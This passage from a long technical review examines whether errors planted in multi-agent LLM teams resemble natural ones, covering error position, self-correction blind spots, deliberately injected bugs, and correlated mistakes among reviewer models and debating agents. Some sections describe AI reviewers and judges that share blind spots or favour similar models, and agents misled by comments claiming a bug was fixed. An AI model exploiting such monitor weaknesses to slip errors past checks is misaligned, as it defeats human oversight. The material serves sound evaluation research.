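An error's relative position is 0 at the first step and 1 at the last, so errors spread evenly over the steps would average 0.5. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.98 on the airline tasks and 1.00, after rounding, on the retail tasks. Always guessing the last step was right 88% of the time on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. With a 70-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks, the average was 0.84. Evenly spread errors would have imitated both these runs and those in Who&When poorly, because they would have come too early on average for these runs and too late for Who&When.

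Some of this pattern comes from the labelling rules. Who&When's annotators chose the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The rules of *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of failures in long runs, do not attribute a failure to a checker that missed an earlier error. In the natural run of the pulse program, the label would go to the planner's message and not to the tester's approval, although MAST could record both. These position labels therefore show where errors enter a run, but not where the team had its best chance to stop them.

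An error's position in a run affects how hard it is to diagnose. *TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of coding agents, found the right step for 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of errors near the middle, depending on the model it used. When an early plan was at fault, it often picked the later step where the flaw first showed in the code. A test that spreads errors evenly across a run could therefore overstate how well such a method works on tasks where most errors come early.

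Where an error occurs also affects how much damage it does. On website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues dropped either the message returning a tool's result or the message in which the worker handed over its evidence. Their sequential and hierarchical teams still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when the tool's result was lost, but in none when the evidence was lost. They did not disrupt the message that first gives the team its task, because doing so can stop the work from starting. That is reasonable in a study of lost and damaged messages, but a requirement can be missing from that first message without stopping the work.

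Errors also cluster in particular agents. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When, the agent that browses the web made more of the decisive errors than any other agent. Huang and colleagues usually corrupted the agent that did the main work, which may be a fair approximation for such a team but would be less suitable for one that usually fails in planning.

### How many errors a run contains

AgenTracer, VERSE and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* each plant one error per run, while *Aegis* plants 2.6 on average. Natural runs often contain several errors. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that more than one agent made mistakes in many of their failed runs. TRAIL, another collection of annotated agent traces, has 841 errors in 148 traces, or 5.7 per trace. The ChatDev and MetaGPT runs on open models averaged between 2.1 and 8.0 of MAST's failure modes per run.

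Aegis is closer to natural traces in its number of errors than a protocol that plants a single error, but a run with 2.6 planted errors may be in much worse condition than a natural run with 2.6 labels. Several labels in a natural trace can come from one mistake, as the failed login showed, whereas Aegis plants its errors separately and doesn't count any further consequences. In MacNet, the pipeline targeted an average of 3.6 of the four agents, which leaves hardly any untargeted agents to notice a problem.

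The number of injected errors also makes the failure rates harder to interpret. LLM-Debate may have failed so often because its structure makes it vulnerable, as Kong and colleagues suggest, but the pipeline also corrupted about two of its three agents on average. When a team decides by consensus, two wrong agents can easily outweigh one that is right. Corrupting one agent in every team would be a fairer test of structure.

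### Why an even spread can be the right choice

Kong and colleagues deliberately spread the errors in Aegis evenly across 14 modes so that a model trained on the data would recognise them all without being biased towards any. If they had copied MAST's proportions, the dataset would contain about 211 cases of information withholding instead of 1,713. A model trained on so few might fail to recognise that mode, which would be a serious weakness in a team like AppWorld's, where agents depend on each other for information.

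Stress tests have a similar justification, because a rare failure can do serious damage and a team that has never faced one may have no defence against it. Kwok and colleagues also present their planted faults as a way to cover more kinds of error, and warn against treating them as a sample of natural ones.

This is a good reason for even coverage if the results are reported separately for each kind of error, but it does not justify averaging them into a single score for how well a team copes in normal use. When Jia and colleagues gave agents overlapping roles, MetaGPT kept only 24% to 32% of its successes. Such a result would pull down the average, even though the closest natural failure mode, disobeying a role, accounts for only 1.5% of MAST's labels.

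## Are injected errors easier to notice and correct?

A team recovers from an error only if its agents notice and repair it. Planted errors that match natural ones in kind, frequency and position could still mislead if agents find them easier to notice or repair. Several comparisons suggest that planted errors are often easier, which would make teams look better at recovering than they are, although other features of injection tests make teams look worse than they are.

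### A test with almost perfect imitations

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, wanted to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A program trained only on good driving drifted towards the edge of its lane because it had never learned to recover. Its developers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the program to steer back.

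The researchers trained small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. One copy of each model learned from correct solutions only. Another copy learned from a set in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. This copy learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

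The researchers studied trained models' mistakes to make the planted errors realistic. In multiplication, their injector added or dropped a carry in half of the faulty additions and mostly changed one or two digits in the other faulty steps. In Sudoku, half of the planted moves were invalid and half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

They then checked how well the injector imitated natural errors in multiplication. For each of 100 solutions with a natural error, they drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step and looked for an exact match. They found a match in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3. For 70% of Qwen2.5's natural errors, the injector produced the same wrong step in more than 15% of draws. The paper reports no such check for Sudoku.

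In the main test, the researchers cut off each solution just after its first error and had the copy trained on planted errors continue it. The natural errors came from the copy that had learned only from correct solutions. An error counted as recognised if the model's next line was the admission, and as corrected if the line after that was right.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
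|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Both rates also fell steeply in the other combinations of model and task. The training improved overall accuracy only a little. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and on Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma 3.

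### Why an identical mistake can be harder to correct

Even an injected error that exactly copies a natural one lacks the conditions that produced the original. The injector picks steps at random, so it mostly corrupts steps that the model can do, whereas a natural error occurs at a step the model got wrong by itself. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model always gets the same one wrong. An error planted at random will fall on one of the other 19 steps 95% of the time, and the model can repair it by redoing the step. Redoing the step it always gets wrong will produce the same wrong number.

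Qwen2.5 sometimes did this in multiplication, announcing a mistake and then writing the same wrong step again. It is unclear how often, because two statements by Wu and colleagues conflict. They report that the model repeated the original error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct one, but also that a model that recognised an error without correcting it almost always repeated it. By the rates in the table, errors that were recognised but not corrected make up about 63% of the failures ((78 − 40) / (100 − 40)), which would put the repeat rate well above 25%.

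Another explanation the researchers considered is that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, but Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell even further there.

These results can't be used to estimate the size of the gap for an agent team, because the models were tiny, the tasks were simple, and each model worked without a calculator or a teammate to check its work. The models had also been trained on injected errors, which may explain part of the gap, whereas developers do not normally train a team on errors from the injector that will test it. The experiment does show that an injector can reproduce the text of natural errors almost perfectly and still produce errors that are much easier to correct.

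Huang and colleagues' result from a real team supports the same conclusion. They added two defences to Self-collaboration, the team with an analyser, a coder and a tester. The Challenger is an instruction to each agent to question what it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. The team solved 76.2% of the programming problems with no planted errors or defences, 40.9% under AutoInject, and 73.8% under AutoInject with both defences. The defences therefore recovered 93% of the loss from planted errors. But without planted errors, they raised the score only from 76.2% to 76.8%, which is one problem out of 164.

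The agents could repair most of the planted errors but made almost no net progress on the natural ones. This is most likely because AutoInject mainly caused failures on problems the team could otherwise solve, while the natural failures were on problems it could not. Extra checking can also introduce new mistakes, which may have offset some repairs in the net figure.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

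An agent's response also depends on who seems to have made the error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong statement either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the paper's example, the model explained that the answer was 2 when a user asked for 1 + 1 and suggested 3, but stopped without correcting the error when the 3 was already in its own answer.

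Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui tested models on school maths problems with planted errors. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user, but only 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own answer. This relative drop in accuracy, about 97%, is the model's blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not reasoning models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot in the non-reasoning models by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely includes mistakes and corrections.

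In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (June 2026) reported a similar effect in agents. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some runs they also showed it a copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. The most effective label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rejected the claim in 53% of cases without the copy and in 93% when the copy was labelled as a user message. In a check with Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the label seems to matter more than the repetition.

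The number of correct final answers changed little, because the models often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false claim. In a team, explicitly rejecting the false claim is still useful, since another agent may already be relying on it.

Neither study tested models released in 2026. The blind spot is probably smaller in those models, because reasoning models are now common. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, corrected every error, however the errors were labeled.

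Tsui points out that a team may partly avoid the blind spot because one agent's output becomes another's input. A coder might overlook a wrong divisor in its own earlier message that a tester using the same model would question. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies this idea to a single model by having it review its work in a fresh session, though the study doesn't measure the blind spot directly. The protection also depends on the team's prompts. When a false claim was labelled as memory, Qwen2.5 72B adopted it in 3.3% of cases by default and in 70% when told to trust the memory without checking. GPT-5 behaved similarly under the blind-trust fault in Table-Critic.

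In an injection test, the planted error therefore has to be labeled as coming from the same source as the natural error it represents. If AutoInject changes a coder's message before the tester reads it, the tester sees a colleague's error, as it would if the coder had made the mistake. But if an experimenter plants a false tool result to test whether an agent would catch its own mistake, the label makes the error easier to catch than it would be in practice.

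Changing the label helps much less with natural errors. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. On one set of maths problems, the rates were 9.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 65.2% and 89.5% for the errors planted in school maths. Many of the natural errors came from harder problems, but the rates were still only about 12% after two sets of olympiad-level questions were excluded. The models had also already failed these problems, so they may have lacked the knowledge to solve them. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the blind spot, but an agent reviewing its own natural errors is in the same situation.

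### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) come closer to ordinary software work in *BugPilot*. They used a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to produce bugs in existing programs in two ways. They either told the agent to introduce a bug, or asked it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the cases where it accidentally broke an existing test. They then measured how often agents using three models fixed the bugs.

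| Model fixing the bugs | Deliberate bugs fixed | Accidental bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were harder for the two stronger models than the injected ones. The gap was about the same for GPT-5, which wrote none of the bugs, as for Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote all of them, so a model's difficulty with its own mistakes is unlikely to be the main explanation.

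The size of the change is a better candidate. Changes that introduced accidental bugs averaged 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, while those that introduced deliberate bugs averaged 435 tokens across 1.3 files. This gap makes it hard to isolate the effect of intention, but it partly reflects a real difference between planted and natural errors. An agent that makes a mistake while building something leaves it among a lot of other new code, whereas an agent told to create a bug can change a few lines and stop.

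The experiment measures repair, not detection, because every bug made at least one test fail and the fixing agent received a description of the problem. The results also give no reason to think that natural errors are always harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70.8% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection from human-written software, but a smaller share of each kind of agent-made bug.

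*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI systems that review scientific papers detect errors. The researchers used language models to plant 1,164 contradictions, one at a time, in 257 papers on AI. Their own review system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, and a smaller share of those in minor details. On papers that scientists had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason in 26% of cases and exactly matched that reason in 16%.

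Some of this drop must come from other differences. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, and the notes explaining the withdrawals were sometimes too vague to match. But the planted contradictions could also have been easier to notice, because human readers judged that 34% of the 50 they read did not fit the surrounding sentences.

How an error is made can affect how easily it is detected, even when the subject stays the same. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the false citations made by altering details, but 66% of those generated by a language model.

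Software testers had the same problem earlier with fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that planted bugs were significantly easier to discover than real ones, partly because the injector placed them along paths through the program that it could already reach. *Aegis* has a similar restriction because it starts from successful runs.

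### When a planted error improves the result

A planted error can also lead a team to fix a natural one. Huang and colleagues tested AutoInject on 36 combinations of team, task and model. In ten of them, the team scored higher with planted errors than without. AutoTransform, which makes an agent produce the errors itself, led to only one such gain.

The largest gain was 12.1%, for the debating team MAD on comparing chatbot answers. That task has only 80 items, so the figure is probably a relative increase, such as from 33 correct answers to 37, and could easily be due to chance. The paper's transcripts are better evidence that planted errors sometimes help, because they show how the errors help.

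In one transcript, two agents in Camel are writing a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The function already contains a natural error: it returns 0 for the first number, where the task requires 1. AutoInject changes the lines just below, replacing the case for the second number with a case for the third. The other agent notices the planted error and asks for a correction, but does not mention the natural one. When the first agent rewrites the code, it corrects both. (The paper prints only part of the new version, which doesn't show whether the agent also repaired the loop for later numbers, where the original was off by one.)

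Huang and colleagues call this double checking. They also suggest that when agents in a debate keep repeating the same arguments, an obvious error can help by giving them something new to discuss.

These accidental repairs can hide the harm that planted errors do. Suppose a team normally solves 60 tasks out of 100. Planted errors make it fail six of those, but the extra checking they prompt helps it solve six others that it would normally fail. The total is still 60, so comparing totals would suggest that the planted errors did no harm. The robustness score that Jia and colleagues use counts only the tasks the team solved without planted errors, so it would be 54/60, or 90%.

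### Errors that attract attention

A badly corrupted message may do less damage than a slightly corrupted one if the obvious error prompts another agent to ask for a new version. AutoInject provides some evidence for this. With a fifth of the coder's messages corrupted, raising the share of bad lines in those messages from 40% to 60% helped three of the six teams. Out of 164 problems, MetaGPT solved seven more, and Self-collaboration and MAD each solved four more. The other three teams did slightly worse.

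The differences are small, but they fit the explanation. When a fifth of the messages are corrupted, an agent that asks for a new version will usually get a clean one. When AutoInject corrupted every message, the replacements were faulty too, and all six teams did worse as the share of faulty lines rose from 40% to 60%.

A team's tools can expose an error that its agents would miss. Semantic errors did more harm than syntactic ones on average, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because semantic errors look like ordinary code. But about two thirds of the average difference came from one team, Self-collaboration, which runs its code through a compiler. With syntactic errors planted, it solved 75.6% of the problems, almost the same as with no planted errors. With semantic errors, it solved 40.9%. For the other five teams, the average difference was only about three percentage points. A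 test that used mostly syntactic errors would therefore make Self-collaboration look almost unaffected by faults, although a compiler would not detect that the pulse program left out the zeros.

The text around an error can also make it harder to notice. In another of the paper's examples, a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero returns "false" where it should return "true". The agents noticed the mistake when the code had no comment, but accepted it when a comment on the faulty line claimed that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six teams.

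How noticeable an injected error is also depends on the model that writes it. Wu and colleagues tried having language models inject errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or made one that looked unnatural. AutoInject used GPT-3.5, so some of its errors may have had these flaws. The errors GPT-5 wrote for *CORRECT* seem to be free of them.

### Which way the results are biased

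The biases run in both directions, and a single test can contain several of them.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the team's apparent resilience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on steps the team can do | Too high | An agent can repair the error by repeating the step |
| A user's or tool's error stands in for an agent's own | Too high | Many models correct other people's errors more readily |
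| Most errors break the syntax | Too high for teams with a compiler | Most natural failures raise no alarm |
| Only total scores count | Too high | Accidental repairs offset some of the damage |
| The injector tries to deceive the team | Too low | Natural mistakes are not usually designed to escape notice |
| The injector corrupts every message from an agent | Too low | It undoes each repair |

Suppose the tester of the pulse program notices 90% of wrong divisors, and the coder repairs every one that the tester points out. If an experimenter plants one wrong divisor in each run, the team recovers in 90% of runs. If the experimenter plants the error again in every new version, the team never recovers. Now suppose the tester notices 30% of forgotten zeros, and the coder rejects half of the tester's corrections. The team then recovers from 15% of these natural errors, which is far from both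 test results. If a different coder accepted every correction, the team would recover from 30% of them, but both test results would stay the same.

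## What changes when agents make the same mistakes together?

A team's main defence against one agent's mistake is another agent that does not make it. Most injection tests leave this defence in place because they corrupt only one agent, as AutoInject does by default. Natural errors often have a cause that several agents share, which weakens the defence. A coder and a tester that run on the same model may overlook the same problem. They may also follow the same incomplete instruction, rely on the same wrong document or accept the same mistaken message from earlier in the run.

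### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose three agents review a coder's programs. Each misses 20% of the errors, and the team catches an error if at least one reviewer reports it. If the reviewers miss errors independently, the team misses 0.8% of them (0.2³).

Now suppose the reviewers all run on the same model, and that model cannot detect 10% of errors. Each reviewer independently misses 11.1% of the remaining errors. Each still misses 20% overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111), so testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference. But 10.1% of errors now get past all three (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³), almost 13 times as many as before.

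The pairwise correlation ρ measures this dependence. If *p* is the rate at which each reviewer misses errors and *p*₂ is the rate at which two given reviewers both miss the same error, then

ρ = (*p*₂ − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In the example, *p*₂ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111², or 0.111, so ρ is (0.111 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.44. With *N* reviewers, the proportion who miss an error varies from one error to the next, and the variance of that proportion is

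*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

When ρ is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to *N*, which is why it helps to average independent opinions. When ρ is higher, extra reviewers help less. The number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The three reviewers are therefore worth about 1.6 independent ones. Ten would be worth 2.0, and adding more could never raise this above 1/ρ, or 2.25.

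The effective number describes how an average behaves but does not determine how often all reviewers miss the same error. Suppose errors range gradually from easy to hard to detect, instead of being either visible or invisible. If the probability of missing an error follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.25 and 1, each reviewer still misses 20% of errors and ρ is still 0.44. Ten such reviewers would all miss the same error in 2.4% of cases, compared with 10% for ten reviewers with the blind spot.

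A test that disables one agent can even favour the team with the blind spot. The table shows what happens when an experimenter makes one of the three reviewers approve everything.

| | Independent reviewers | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that all three miss | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Errors that escape once one reviewer approves everything | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of previously caught errors that the team still catches | 96.8% | 98.9% |

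The last row works like the robustness score that Jia and colleagues use. The team with the blind spot scores better on it, even though that team lets through more errors both before and after the injection, because its third reviewer was adding so little that losing that reviewer hardly matters.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The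 students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same test 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

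The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in more than one program. The unshared faults they describe were slips, such as using the wrong variable to index an array. The shared ones were misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled only one of the two possible arrangements. Planted code errors tend to resemble the slips. Mistakes in indexing or ranges, for example, were the largest group in Huang and colleagues' sample of AutoInject's errors.

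Programs that share a misunderstanding do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. The number of agents that make the same kind of mistake is therefore a poor measure of how often they fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults were so common because some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and because ordinary testing may remove the unshared faults while leaving the shared ones. The effect of testing could be large in an agent team. Suppose the coder runs on the same model as the three reviewers and checks its own work before sending it. Of its 100 errors, 10 are undetectable to the model, and the coder removes 80 of the other 90. Half of the 20 errors that reach the reviewers are then undetectable to all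 of them. If an experimenter instead plants errors after the coder's check, only 10% of them might be undetectable.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed the work. A later experiment also found more shared failures than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents using 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

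Using different programming languages made almost no difference. Shape of Code counts the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and finds 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were 429 shared failures in total, at least 416 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in each language.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought that none of their shared faults came from the specification. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Knight and Leveson's students could email questions about the requirements, while the agents had the document, some examples and a short prompt.

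Voting still helped. The researchers simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures, which means the other 5,452 averaged about 416 each, slightly more than the average single program. A group either avoided the common mistakes or contained enough programs with the same mistake to outvote any correct one.

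### How often models share mistakes

Reviewers in an agent team usually judge work instead of writing their own versions, but their models may have similar gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where questions usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

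Random choice is a lenient baseline, because question writers often include wrong answers that are meant to look plausible. The measure still matters for a team that votes, since two agents who are both wrong form a majority only when they make the same mistake.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic architecture. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, each similarity was associated with an increase in agreement of about seven percentage points. Accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A developer who replaces several weak models with strong ones may therefore get fewer errors overall but a larger proportion of shared ones.

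*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a measure called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which CAPA calculates from the models' accuracy. It also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, not just the answer it chooses. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

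Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge free-form answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A tester from the same model family as the coder could be too lenient in the same way.

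*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, July 2026) provides the most direct measurements for a panel of reviewers. It reports 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to accept or reject claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimate how strongly two agents' scores move together, which they call the latent correlation.

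Asking the same model again produced almost no new information. The median latent correlation between repeated samples was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For openly available models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. Latent correlation is a different measure from ρ in the reviewer example. For agents that each err 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37, so three of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents.

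With equally accurate agents, Li and Hai can calculate how many errors would remain if the panel were infinitely large. If each agent is right with probability *q* and the latent correlation is *r*, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*q*) / √*r*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. When *q* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.6, the limit is about 13.9%. Adding agents forever would therefore remove less than a third of a single agent's 20% error rate.

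The "state" in the paper's title is whether the item under review is good or bad. Reviewers' votes can be more strongly correlated in one state than in the other, which affects how to interpret their agreement. Suppose half of the programs the three reviewers receive contain an error, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound programs, independently of the others. If the reviewers also miss errors independently, a program that all three approve has a 1.1% chance of being faulty, and one approved two to one has a 28% chance. With the shared blind spot, the chances are 12.2% after unanimous approval and 10.9% after a split vote. Unanimous approval is then slightly weaker evidence that a program is sound than a split vote is, because all three reviewers approve every program whose error is invisible to them.

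Two of the four tasks used errors planted in maths solutions and programs, so some of the measured correlation may come from those errors. Planting an error in a coder's work removes the link between the coder's weaknesses and the reviewers', but reviewers that share a model may still miss the same planted error.

### What debate does to correlation

Agents that start with different opinions may not keep them. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this in teams of three copies of the same model, which was Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. The copies answered a question separately, then read each other's responses and revised their own. In a control condition called reflection, they reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others' responses.

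After three rounds, all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often in debate than in reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Compared with a majority vote on the initial answers, debate raised accuracy by about one point for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear change for Llama. But debate also made agreement less informative. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The corresponding ρ was at least 0.90 in debate and at most about 0.38 in reflection.

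These results come from small models in one form of debate, and larger models might evaluate each other's arguments better. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) also found little benefit from discussion itself. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% over seven question sets when they voted without debating, while the best form of debate reached 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of an agent that treats other agents' answers as evidence without judging their quality. Suppose the agent's belief is equivalent to six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and it hears from another agent with the same belief. With probability 0.6, the other agent gives the right answer, and the first agent's belief in that answer rises to 7/11. Otherwise it falls to 6/11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. Discussion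 of this kind brings the agents closer to agreement without making them more accurate on average, which is roughly what Batra and colleagues observed.

When a group of three agents split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. An error planted in one of three otherwise correct agents starts in the minority, so discussion will usually remove it. But a common cause can give two agents the same error before either has read a message, and discussion will then usually spread it to the third. The same debate could therefore appear to correct errors in an injection test but spread natural errors in use. Pitre and colleagues' natural debates fit this account, since the initial majority usually prevailed whether it was right or wrong.

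A correct minority answer can sometimes be recovered. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three agents from different companies. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 39.1% of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. The paper attributes the 25.5% to correlated errors, but independent agents could produce the same figure. On questions with two possible answers, for example, the minority would be right in 25.5% of splits if each agent were independently right 74.5% of the time.

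Their other figures are better evidence of dependence. On 15.7% of the questions, every agent was wrong, so even a perfect rule for choosing among their answers would have failed. If three agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, all three would be wrong on only 2.7% of questions.

Having another language model judge the split debates lowered the team's accuracy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful method, which finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverged and has a specially trained model compare the evidence on each side. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school maths and 82% on harder competition problems. It works only if some agent has found the right answer, so it offers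 little protection against a mistake that all the agents share.

### Errors that lead to more errors

One agent's errors can also be correlated over time. Sometimes a later result is wrong only because it relies on an earlier flawed one, such as when the coder correctly follows the planner's incomplete instructions. An agent may also become more likely to make new mistakes once its history contains some.

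Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this with a very simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

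The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

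Self-conditioning can produce many more errors without changing how often a run is free of them. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each. It will finish without an error 37% of the time and average one error per run. If its error rate instead rises to 10% after its first mistake, it will finish without an error just as often but average 4.3 errors per run, because the extra errors all occur in runs that already contain one.

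AutoInject does not reproduce this clustering when it decides at random whether to corrupt each message, because each decision is independent of the previous ones. But a single planted error could start a cluster if the agent then makes further mistakes of its own, which a test that counts only the planted error would miss.

The evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted errors, and a model might respond differently to a history of mistakes it had actually made. Sinha and colleagues looked for natural examples in annotated agent failures, searching for annotations in which an agent repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. An agent stuck on a hard task could look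 the same, so these figures are weak evidence that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Since reasoning models are now common, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem in current teams, at least on simple tasks. These models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned, which may be why they were unaffected. An agent in a team often has to use earlier messages, so it cannot always avoid their errors this way.

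### Mixed models, separate evidence and faults that spread

A team can make its agents' errors less correlated, but the right remedy depends on the cause. The table applies this to the pulse program. Its entries are inferences from how each cause works, not experimental results.

| What the coder and tester share | How both could go wrong | Would different models help? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|---|
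| A model | Both treat 0 as an ordinary reading | Often, but not always | A test with known answers |
| An instruction | The planner leaves out the sentence about zeros | Hardly | Access to the user's request |
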